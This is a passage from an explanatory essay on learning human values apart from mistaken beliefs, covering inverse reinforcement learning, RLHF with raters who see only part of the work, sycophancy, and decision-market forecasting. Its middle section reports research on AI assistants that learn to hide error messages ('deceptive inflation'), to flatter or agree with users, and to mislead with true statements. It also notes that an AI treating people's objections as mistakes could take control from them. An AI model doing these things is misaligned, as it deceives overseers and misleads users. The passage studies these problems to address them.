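Since choices alone don't determine a person's values and beliefs, a designer who wants to keep the two apart has to collect them separately from the beginning. (Whether an AI can learn people's values from their behaviour with the help of further assumptions is a separate problem.)

A strict separation, with no beliefs in the metric and no value judgments in the forecasts, is also impossible for most real decisions, but responsibility can still be divided. The council decides what counts as an injury and how many hours it is worth, and the forecasters decide how many injuries to expect. Each can change its own figures without the other's permission, but must justify them with reasons suited to its role. A forecaster can't defend an estimate of 3 injuries on the grounds that a higher one would get a popular plan rejected, and the council can't treat an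 accurate forecast as proof that it chose the right value.

This division can still work when values and beliefs mix a little, if both sides record their assumptions openly. When the council uses speeding as a proxy for danger, it should publish its belief that speeding causes injuries, so that the forecasters can tell it if the belief is false. When the forecasters have to classify a doubtful case, they should publish their rule, so that the council can object if the rule favours one kind of mistake. A group that works this way must also accept that it will sometimes reject a plan that all its members support, because their reasons for supporting it can't all be true.

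## Can an AI learn what people value without absorbing their mistaken beliefs?

The bus council could state its values as a single number. Most people couldn't define a good education or a fair hiring process that way, so developers often have an AI system learn values from people's choices, or from their ratings of its work. But choices and ratings depend on beliefs as well as values. Someone who misses a train because of an out-of-date timetable didn't want to be late, yet an AI that learned only from their behaviour might conclude that they did.

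### One choice, several explanations

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, usually assumes that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an AI could infer without this assumption. They describe a person as a *reward function*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs.

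In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob might hold would beat it, by giving him four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, so that the better hand wins the money, or fold and give up. She calls, and at least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | What Alice wants | What she believes | How she chooses |
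|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To win money | She probably has the better hand | Picks the best action for her goal |
| Anti-rational | To flatter Bob by letting him win | She probably has the better hand | Picks the worst action for her goal |
| Misinformed | To flatter Bob by letting him win | Bob's confidence means he has four tens | Picks the best action for her goal |

An assistant that accepts the rational explanation should help Alice win. If it accepts either of the others, it should help her lose.

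Watching Alice play more hands would not by itself show what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The ambiguity therefore remains even if the AI knows what a person would do in every possible situation. It is broader than the ambiguity between probabilities and utilities, which affects even people who choose consistently. Whatever the AI does, its actions would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some goal that fits the person's behaviour.

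Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can't identify people's values by preferring the simplest explanation of their behaviour, as scientists do, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose the AI has found the true explanation. It could reverse the sign of every value and have the planner pick the lowest-scoring action instead of the highest. The behaviour would be exactly the same and the program would be barely longer, so the AI can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

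Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the true one. One is that Alice values doing exactly what she does in each situation, for its own sake. Any program that explains all of Alice's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and this explanation needs almost nothing more. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include many oddities like this.

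It is a conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and the results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make the true explanation the shortest. But in any ordinary language, reversing the signs takes very little code, which is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably find the true one.

### Adding assumptions about human error

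People guess one another's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, assumptions about goals and rationality that don't come from observation alone. For example, assuming that people rarely pick the worst available option would rule out the anti-rational Alice but not the misinformed one, so an AI also needs some way to work out what people believe.

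One approach is to assume that either people's goals or their beliefs are known, then infer the other from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Given that goal, researchers could use the direction of players' serves to infer how they thought each serve would affect their chances. Similarly, someone who assumes that people's beliefs are correct can infer their goals. But this is the wrong assumption for an AI that is supposed to know more than the people it learns from.

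Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred both at once. They defined a large set of possible people, each with particular preferences, beliefs and degrees of short-sightedness, and used Bayes' rule to compare them:

P(person given actions) ∝ P(actions given person) × P(person)

In one of the paper's examples, a walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. Perhaps the walker wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed, or perhaps they wanted vegetarian food and took the long route to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. The model keeps both possibilities and tracks how the walker's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. The route is evidence that the walker likes noodles if they were confident the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it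 was closed.

The method can also infer a preference that differs from the most frequent choice. In another example, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips out of three, but on the third took the long route to the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because the detour looked like an effort to resist temptation. A version that did not account for short-sightedness inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café.

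This is encouraging, but the walker was imaginary, so the test shows only that the model's guesses resemble people's. The method also works only if the set of possible people includes someone like the real one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems, estimating their preferences and decision-making flaws together from how they play repeated games.

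Asking people what they believe would often be easier than modelling their beliefs. The answer to "Did you know that the noodle shop was closed?" could settle a point that modelling cannot. Manski advises asking people for their expectations, and an AI that is learning their values could do the same. Asking takes extra time and relies on honest answers, and somebody has to guess which beliefs are worth asking about.

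People's beliefs also improve with experience, so their early choices are poor evidence of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI that infers a person's goals by watching them while they are still learning. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and proves that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

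Making assumptions about human error is also risky, because the more mistakes an AI attributes to someone, the less reason it has to respect their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI designed to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. If the AI's theory of their mistakes were wrong, it might treat their objections as further mistakes.

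### Raters who see only part of the work

Ratings raise a similar problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters were right to value grasping the ball, but they sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball because they mistakenly thought it had succeeded.

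Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on human ratings (RLHF) does in such cases. If a rater sees only part of what happened, their rating reflects an average over what they think might have happened:

Rating = Σ P(what happened given what the rater saw) × value of what happened

This is an expected utility calculated with the rater's own beliefs, so the AI learns to produce work that looks good to someone with those beliefs.

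In their main example, an AI assistant is installing software and can hide error messages. Suppose the rater values an untouched computer at 0, a failed installation with a visible error at −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error at −6. If there is no message, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software. The rating is 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6, much higher than the −5 for a visible error. With these values, hiding errors gets a higher rating unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

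Suspicious raters create a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, so a rater who sees nothing suspects that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving that they worked last week, leaving no time to plan the coming week. They call the hidden errors *deceptive inflation*. They proved that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, an AI that is optimal for ratings but not for the rater's real values must show at least one of these two problems, compared with an AI that is optimal for those values but not for ratings.

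If developers knew exactly what the rater believed, they could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where standard training failed. The corrected version found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one success to luck. The fourth case shows a limit of the approach, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no rating could show how much the rater would mind the hiding.

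Lang and Forré developed a version that models only the features a rater cares about. Suppose a rater gives 3 points for working code and takes off 10 for a security flaw. The rater misses the flaw in one working program and gives it 3 points. A learning system built on the assumption that the rater saw everything will learn no penalty for flaws. The rater then notices a flaw in a second working program and gives it −7. The same system now has two conflicting ratings of flawed code, and the penalty that fits them best is 5. A system with information about what the rater missed can instead treat the first program as code the rater believed to be safe, and it recovers the full penalty of 10.

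The system can learn the penalty for security flaws only if the rater notices at least one. Otherwise, even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs leaves the penalty undetermined, and the system might learn to reward flaws. The belief model doesn't have to be exact, but it must be able to represent whatever the rater cares about and believes. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is still purely theoretical and probably requires a very capable model.

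### How much do ratings encourage flattery?

Raters can also reward an AI for repeating their own mistakes. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models that protected users' self-image more than humans did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Users learn little about values or facts from an assistant that would have supported either side.

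There is good evidence that people like sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes an experiment in which people got advice about personal conflicts in a live chat. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI rated its responses 0.38 points higher, and their wish to use it again was 0.51 points higher. They were also 1.06 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. The AI's manner had no bearing on who was right, so the sycophantic AI seems to have changed people's beliefs without giving them a good reason, and it still received higher ratings.

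Training on ratings can make models more misleading in general. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

But sycophancy may not come mainly from raters. An earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The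 Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example answers that models learn to imitate earlier in training. It measured how closely each dataset matched a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with sycophancy. Both leaned towards sycophancy, but the preference data leaned further than the example answers for only one of the three models tested, OLMo 3.

A small bias in the ratings can still have a large effect, because training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) showed that training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than answers that don't. Suppose a model endorses a false claim in 40% of its answers, and those answers score 0.2 points higher than the rest. Standard RLHF multiplies the odds of endorsing the claim by e^(0.2/β), where a smaller β lets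 training move the model further from its starting point. With the same bias in the ratings, the model would endorse the claim 64% of the time if β is 0.2, and 83% of the time if β is 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested. Their solution is to penalise answers that agree with the user. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would keep the rate at 40%. This prevents training from making the model more sycophantic, but doesn't remove the sycophancy it started with. If much of that comes from the example answers, developers would have to fix those too.

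### Taking the forecast out of the rating

Correcting a rater's beliefs after the fact is difficult, so it may be better to ask for ratings that don't depend on those beliefs. Suppose a resident shares the council's value of 100 hours per injury, but wrongly expects bus plan A to cause 5 injuries a week instead of 3. The resident will reject plan A, even though it is better by their own values.

#### Judging outcomes instead of plans

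The city could ask the resident to choose between results without mentioning the plans. Suppose one option saves 900 hours with 3 injuries and the other saves 600 hours with 1. The resident picks the first, so avoiding an injury must be worth less than 150 hours to them. If the first option saved only 780 hours, they would pick the second, so avoiding an injury must be worth more than 90. A few more questions would narrow the range further, and none of the answers would depend on the resident's forecast for plan A.

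This works only if the description includes everything that matters. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, studied people who compare short fragments of an AI's behaviour, such as a few moves in a chess game. They propose that people score a fragment by adding two things:

Score = value of what happens in the fragment + expected value of what comes next

A chess player who cares only about winning may prefer to capture the queen because they expect this to lead to a win. A system that ignores this expectation would infer that the player values capturing queens for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's method estimates both the player's goal and their expectations, so it can recover the goal even when the expectations are wrong.

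One test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large number for a grid with only 25 squares. Learning was faster when the method compared only paths that ended on the same square, because the expected value of what came next was then the same for both paths and cancelled out.

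Real outcomes are harder to match in this way. A resident who reads "900 hours saved" may imagine parents getting home earlier or shops getting more customers, and these are forecasts too. Longer descriptions leave readers less to imagine but take more effort to judge. People may also misjudge how much they would mind an outcome they have only read about.

#### Rating after the consequences

Alternatively, the city could run plan A for a year and then ask the resident about it. The resident would see 3 injuries a week instead of 5, and approve. The drawback is the delay, and if the plan turns out badly, people get hurt before anyone gives it a low rating.

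Liang and colleagues avoided the delay by simulating the outcome, as in the shopping experiment. They also measured how well the purchases met people's needs, scoring a product that failed the requirement as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable product as 1. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate approval averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. Those who used the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes averaged 0.43.

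A simulation is a forecast and may be wrong. But if the simulator has no access to the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. The simulator's errors therefore don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead anyone, which is a big improvement even if the forecasts are mediocre. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over a long time or in several stages.

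Hindsight also depends on what people find out. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't know whether they had missed a good product. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a more worrying example in users' ratings of real conversations with Claude. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions got above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that the AI had distorted someone's value judgments or actions. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't discovered that the beliefs were false.

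#### Giving raters a forecast

The easiest change is to show the resident a forecast before they rate the plan. If they accept that plan A will cause 3 injuries, they will approve it. If they give the forecast and their own guess equal weight, they will expect 4 injuries, and the two plans will tie. A forecast therefore helps only as much as people trust it, and if it is wrong, greater trust makes the ratings worse.

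The content of the forecast also matters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports randomised experiments on changing how people compare paths. In one experiment, raters saw either each path's total score or how far it fell short of the best possible score. Other experiments trained the raters or reworded the question. Calculating the scores requires the true reward function, which is what developers are trying to learn. A forecast of hours and injuries, however, can be produced without knowing the resident's values.

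If the developer supplies a forecast and records it alongside the rating, they can also replace the forecast later and keep the rating. Lang and Forré's method has to reconstruct what a rater believed, but here the developer already knows what the rater was told. Suppose the resident approves plan A on a forecast of 3 injuries, and it causes 5. The approval is no longer evidence that the resident would accept plan A, but it is still good evidence that they would accept 3 injuries in exchange for the hours saved. This assumes the resident believed the forecast when they gave the rating, which the developer could check by asking how many injuries they expect.

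## Do conditional forecasts show what an action would cause?

A council choosing between bus plans can use a betting market or an AI model to forecast injuries if the city adopts plan A. This "if" can mean "in the cases where the city ends up choosing plan A", which statisticians write as P(outcome | A), or "supposing someone imposed plan A, whatever else was true", which they write as P(outcome | do(A)). The council needs the second forecast to make its decision, but called-off bets, which are cancelled if the city doesn't adopt plan A, pay traders for estimating the first.

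A conditional forecast differs from what the action would cause when the choice itself reveals information about the outcome. Suppose an engineer has inspected the junctions on plan A's new route. Traders think the junctions are equally likely to be safe, in which case the plan would cause 1 injury a week and score 800, or dangerous, in which case it would cause 5 and score 400. If someone imposed the plan regardless of the engineer's findings, it would score 600 on average. But the council has read the engineer's report and will adopt plan A only if the junctions are safe. Buyers in the adoption market get a refund if the junctions are dangerous, so the contract is worth $80 to them instead of $60. The $20 difference is *decision selection bias*, the gap between the outcome expected given that an action is chosen and the outcome the action would cause.

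This council avoids harm because it knows more than the traders do. A neighbouring city with similar junctions but no engineer would make a mistake if it copied the plan because of the $80 price.

### When something else drives both the choice and the outcome

The choice and the outcome can also share a cause. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes a hypothetical US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, with a market on whether North Korea will attack an American city if each candidate wins. The example has seven equally likely states of the world. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them, and whether he does also affects who wins the election.

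| | Attacks if Clinton wins | Attacks if Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 1 state in 2 | 1 state in 2 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 0 states in 1 | 0 states in 2 |
| All states | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |

The example is set up so that the winner doesn't affect the risk of an attack. Forcing either candidate into office would leave it at 2 in 7. But contracts on an attack would trade at 33 cents conditional on a Clinton victory and 25 cents conditional on a Bush victory, because a Clinton victory is a sign that Kim is still in power. Everyone in the example knows all of this, so the difference in prices doesn't come from ignorant traders.

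In principle, the exchange could correct for the common cause by running a separate market for each combination of winner and ruler. The chance of an attack under Clinton is 1/2 if Kim stays and 0 if he goes. Weighting these by the chances that he stays or goes gives 4/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 0 = 2/7, the correct chance. But ten yes-or-no causes would need 1,024 markets per candidate, nearly all of which would end in refunds, and traders might not agree on what the causes were.

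Anders_H's preferred remedy is for the country to commit in advance to electing whichever candidate the market favours. Kim's fate could then affect the election only through the prices. The main dispute since then has been whether this is enough.

### Two coins

The blogger Dynomight uses two coins to argue that conditional forecasts may not show what an action would cause, even when the market fully controls the decision. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads and a 41% chance that it is always tails. Coin A is therefore the better choice by one percentage point. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organiser tosses the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

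Now suppose the organiser will reveal the truth about coin B a day before trading ends. Someone who buys B's contract before then, at a price of x, faces two possibilities:

- B always lands heads (59%). Its price rises to about $1, the organiser tosses it, and the buyer gains 1 − x.
- B always lands tails (41%). Its price collapses, the organiser tosses A instead, and the buyer gets x back.

The buyer of B's contract can't lose, so it is worth buying at any price below $1. Coin A's contract stays at 60 cents, because A has a 60% chance of landing heads whatever the truth about B. Buyers of B's contract get their money back in exactly the cases that make B a worse choice than A.

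The result holds even if traders make some mistakes. If the market chose the wrong coin 10% of the time even after the announcement, B's contract would be worth 0.59 × 0.9 / (0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1), or about 93 cents.

Bolton Bailey turned this thought experiment into a real market. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. By the time trading ended, the prices matched the coins, because the traders had learned which kind of coin B was. The experiment confirmed that early prices can be badly biased, but the bias didn't affect the decision.

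Dynomight then described a version where it would. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, trading stops and the organiser tosses the coin with the higher price. On a 2, the organiser announces whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. Otherwise nothing happens. Trading is as likely to stop before the announcement as after it. A buyer of B wins whenever B always lands heads (59%), and loses only if both B always lands tails and trading stops first (20.5%). The fair price is 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.205), or about 74 cents. At that price, the organiser will toss B if trading stops before the announcement.

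With Dynomight's numbers, this mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But by the same calculation, B's price is above 60 cents whenever its chance of being an always-heads coin is more than about 43%, so the market could choose a coin whose chance of heads is about 17 points lower.

#### Could a different payout fix it?

Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can make traders always bid what they think an action would cause. Suppose a trader pays x for a contract, the final price is y, and the outcome is z. The exchange may pay out any amount f(x, y, z), except that if the final price is below some cutoff c, the city doesn't act and the trader gets x back.

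Take two traders who agree that plan A has a 50% chance of reaching the cutoff, and that it would score 800 in those cases. They disagree only about the cases where the price falls short. One thinks plan A would have scored 400 in them and the other thinks 0. Their estimates for imposing plan A are therefore 600 and 400, which fall on opposite sides of plan B's 500. But the expected payout for both is

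0.5 × x + 0.5 × (expected payout if the price reaches the cutoff)

and they agree on every part of it. They will pay the same for the contract whatever f is, so the price can't reflect their disagreement.

The proof assumes that the two traders agree on the whole joint distribution of prices and outcomes in the cases where the city acts. Dynomight's first version assumed only that they agreed on the average outcome, and a reader pointed out that this was too weak. The proof also assumes that the refund is certain whenever the price is too low, so it would not apply to a city that sometimes carried out rejected plans.

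The theorem shows only that a price needn't equal the effect of an action. A city could still choose well if the better plan always ended up with the higher price. Near the end of trading, a trader who thinks the market is about to reject a good plan can buy until the price passes the cutoff, and will then be paid on the result. Because the trader's own purchases raised the price above the cutoff, that price is no evidence that better-informed traders favour the plan, so the trader should buy only if they think the plan is worth it. This reasoning works if no new information will arrive before the decision. In the version with the daily draw, new information might arrive, and buying B at 61 cents is profitable even for the person whose purchase makes it the favourite.

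### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both coin examples, and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He replies that the bias arises only if new information may appear after traders set a price, and someone then uses that information to make the decision. Otherwise, the decision can't reveal anything that the price doesn't already reflect. Hanson says he has discussed the problem since 1999, and he thinks practical systems can avoid it in three ways.

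One is to let people with inside information trade. If the engineer could bet on plan A, the price would move to about $80 or $40 before the council met, and traders would then learn nothing new from the council's choice.

Another is to announce the timing of the decision just before it happens, so that traders needn't worry about what the council might learn later. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says the market should also measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before that period, to draw out anything traders might be withholding.

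The third applies when nobody knows in advance when the decision will come. Hanson would hold a separate decision at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. Each day, the coin market would have contracts for tossing A now, tossing B now, and waiting. A bet on tossing B now counts only if the organiser tosses it today, before any announcement, so it is worth 59 cents, while a bet on A is worth 60. If waiting is free and the announcement is sure to come, waiting is worth 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84 cents, because the organiser can toss B if it is the good kind and A if it isn't. Adding the option to wait removes the bias and leads to a better decision than tossing either coin now.

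This seems a good answer to the coin example, but it is harder to apply to a government, where relevant news arrives all the time and nobody can schedule it. Hanson's design for futarchy uses two weeks of prices, and MetaDAO's uses three days. In Hanson's design, news in the second week could decide the result, so traders in the first week are in roughly the same position as someone buying coin B. Shorter periods would reduce the problem but leave less time for research. Inside trading creates another problem, since an official who can bet on a decision may be tempted to choose the option that earns them money.

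Hanson also argues that the bias rarely changes which option looks best. In his example, a company is deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the shares would be worth either way, while traders know only the range of possibilities. He found one pattern of possibilities in which keeping the executive looks better based on the prices, although dismissal is better based on the traders' information. In most of the other patterns he drew, the ranking was correct. His diagrams can't show how often the ranking is wrong in practice, because that depends on what officials know that traders don't.

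### The Bronze Bull

Other critics reply that a market can create the bias even without insiders or news. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull for Times Square that would do slightly more harm than good. Traders might reason that a country approves such extravagance only when its economy is strong, so contracts that pay out if the bull goes ahead would be worth more.

Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each equally likely, and the bull lowers it by 2. Suppose also that the bull is approved 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad times.

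| | Chance of good times | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Given that the market approves the bull | 80% | 88 |
| Given that the market rejects it | 20% | 60 |
| If someone imposed the bull | 50% | 73 |
| If someone banned it | 50% | 75 |

The conditional prices favour the bull by 28 points, although it makes the country 2 points worse off. The same reasoning would count against a useful bailout, because approving one suggests a crisis is coming. The effect is largest when traders are least sure about the economy. If they gave good times a 90% chance, the bull's apparent advantage would fall to 12 points. The critics see this as especially damaging, since markets are supposed to be most useful when knowledge is scattered and uncertain.

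The assumption about approval is weak because approval in a futarchy depends on the prices. With prices of 88 and 60, the country would build the bull every time. Approval would then be equally common in good times and bad, so it would not be evidence about the economy, and the price conditional on approval would have to fall from 88 to 73.

Even so, the bull could still be approved if traders thought that a rejection would be a terrible sign. The rejection price might then stay at 60, and no rejection would happen to prove them wrong. Someone who correctly valued the country without the bull at 75 could buy rejection contracts at 60, but a small purchase would not change the decision and would be refunded. A trader with enough money could do better by buying until the rejection price passed 73. The country would then reject the bull, and the trader would own contracts worth 75 on average.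 The traders' mistaken belief can therefore last only while nobody has both the money and the confidence to make such a large purchase.

The critics also argue that traders benefit from the shared belief. Someone with good news about the economy can put all their money into the approval market, knowing that approval is likely. Their purchases raise the approval price, which reinforces the belief. But someone with bad news would sell in the rejection market. That lowers the rejection price and makes the bull more likely to be approved in bad times, which undermines the belief.

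So the example doesn't show that futarchy would systematically approve wasteful monuments. It is much more convincing when officials make the decision and use the market only for advice, because officials may build monuments when money is plentiful. It also shows that traders have little financial incentive to correct the price of an option that everyone expects the market to reject.

### Ford's markets

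There is little evidence on how large the bias is in practice. The case critics cite comes from Ford, which ran prediction markets for its employees in the mid-2000s. In some of these, employees bet on whether a proposed car feature would attract enough customer interest *if* Ford tested it in conventional market research. That research was expensive, and Ford wanted the markets to narrow down the list of features to test.

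The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that features with high prices did about as well as traders expected, while those with low and intermediate prices did much worse. Features that traded below their starting price never reached the required level of interest. Decision selection bias could explain these overestimates. An employee who thought a built-in vacuum cleaner was a silly idea might still have reasoned that, if Ford chose to test it, somebody must have seen good evidence for it.

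But these markets are weak evidence for either side. The apparent overpricing may simply reflect how untested features were recorded. Ford later told the researchers that some features had never been shown to customers, and that the exchange may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero. If so, the records count untested features as failures, and a feature priced at 30% would look overpriced even if 30% was a good estimate of how it would have done in a test. Ford also changed the markets partway through, because settling them would have told employees which features it had tested and how customers reacted. After the change, traders were mostly guessing what other traders would think.

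### Forecasters who steer the decision

The discussion so far assumes that traders bid what a contract is worth to them. But a forecaster can also profit by misreporting, even if they care about the decision only because it affects their score. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the final forecast rates as more likely to make a profit.

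| | Current forecast | Last expert's belief | What the expert reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that solar is profitable | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that wind is profitable | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

The market rewards each expert for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the option the company chooses. If the last expert is honest about both options, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they had nothing to add to the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar. The expert then earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, and the company makes the worse investment.

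The bus driver earned nothing for information that stopped a bad plan, but this expert gets paid for the same kind of information by making sure a bad plan goes ahead.

Tuomas Sandholm and Abraham Othman noticed the problem in 2010. They proved that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking action can't guarantee honesty from a single expert with any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. Chen and colleagues showed what it would take to keep every forecast in a decision market honest. Each action must have some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. Given that, the decision-maker can take any ordinary scoring rule that rewards honesty and divide the score by the probability of the action:

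Payment = ordinary score / probability that the decision-maker chose this action

Suppose the company follows the forecast 99% of the time and picks the other option 1% of the time. An honest expert now has a 1% chance of being paid for the solar correction, but the payment is 100 times as large, so the correction still earns 2/9 (0.22) on average. Lying about wind would cost the expert 0.32 on average, more than the whole gain from solar.

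Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students would ignore questions that could never be graded, but they have reason to prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the assistant gives more weight to those rarely chosen. The result applies to experts who try to do well on each forecast as they make it. Someone who plans several trades ahead might still mislead other traders first and correct them later.

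According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact probability of each action, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception in which the decision needn't be random. Everyone reports at the same time without seeing the other reports, so each person is unsure which action the combined reports will favour, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as a random choice. The method relies on technical assumptions about what people believe about one another, and it gives up the open trading that lets people in a market learn from the price. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, still describe turning market forecasts into decisions as a hard problem.

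### What randomisation costs

Lotteries also remove decision selection bias, as long as bets count only when a lottery made the decision. A lottery's result doesn't depend on inside information or the state of the economy. If the organiser sometimes chose between the coins by lottery, and only those tosses settled the bets, B's contract would be worth 59 cents even before the announcement. The Bronze Bull would be priced at 73 and its absence at 75.

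The rule limiting which bets count is essential. In the Bronze Bull example, deciding 5% of cases by a coin toss but settling every bet as usual would reduce the bull's apparent advantage only from 28 points to 26.5.

In Hanson's version, a government commits to rolling two dice before each decision and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to decide. Prices conditional on that roll are then causal estimates, which the government can use the other 35 times out of 36. However, it must sometimes adopt a policy that everyone expects to be harmful. Hanson suggests a less drastic alternative: randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted. This would give good estimates of what happens *without* a policy, as long as traders can bet separately on the random rejections. Hanson acknowledges that estimates of what happens *with* the policy could still be biased.

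Rare lotteries also produce extreme payments. An expert whose score is multiplied by 100 may win or lose a lot of money by chance, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision-maker faces large worst-case losses. The paper proposes to avoid lotteries by scoring forecasts against a proxy for the unobserved result, an idea borrowed from systems that grade people against their peers.

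There is a further problem if officials can see the prices. Suppose a city must choose between two contractors. In 1% of cases, it tosses a coin and settles the bets. In the other 99%, it refunds all bets, and officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. The worse contractor could buy its own contracts to keep their price high. It would then win the work through the officials' choice 0.99 × 0.8 = 79.2% of the time, but would lose its stake only when the coin toss picked it, which happens 0.5% of the time. If the work is worth $1 million, the contractor would break even with a stake of

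$1 million × 0.792 / 0.005 = $158.4 million

or about 160 times the value of the work. More frequent lotteries would reduce this figure, but only by leaving more decisions to chance:

| Decisions made by lottery | Largest stake that breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 158 times the contract's value |
| 5% | 30 times |
| 10% | 14 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times |

This is a limit, not a forecast, and it assumes that the contractor would otherwise get nothing and would lose its whole stake if the bets count. Other traders could bet against the contractor and collect its losses. But if they had to match its stake, their expected return would be only about 0.5%, and most of them could earn more by lending the money to a government.

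An exchange could help honest traders by opening many markets together and announcing that it will settle just one, chosen at random. Traders could then use the same dollar to back bets in all of them, since they could lose it only once. The contractor, who cares about a single decision, would benefit less.

Whether randomising is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on the decision. A city can easily draw lots to decide which bus routes get a new timetable, and it makes hundreds of such choices, but a country can't decide whether to go to war that way.

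### Asking one AI model

Both problems can also arise when a city asks an AI model "what happens if we adopt plan A?", even though this involves no traders or refunds.

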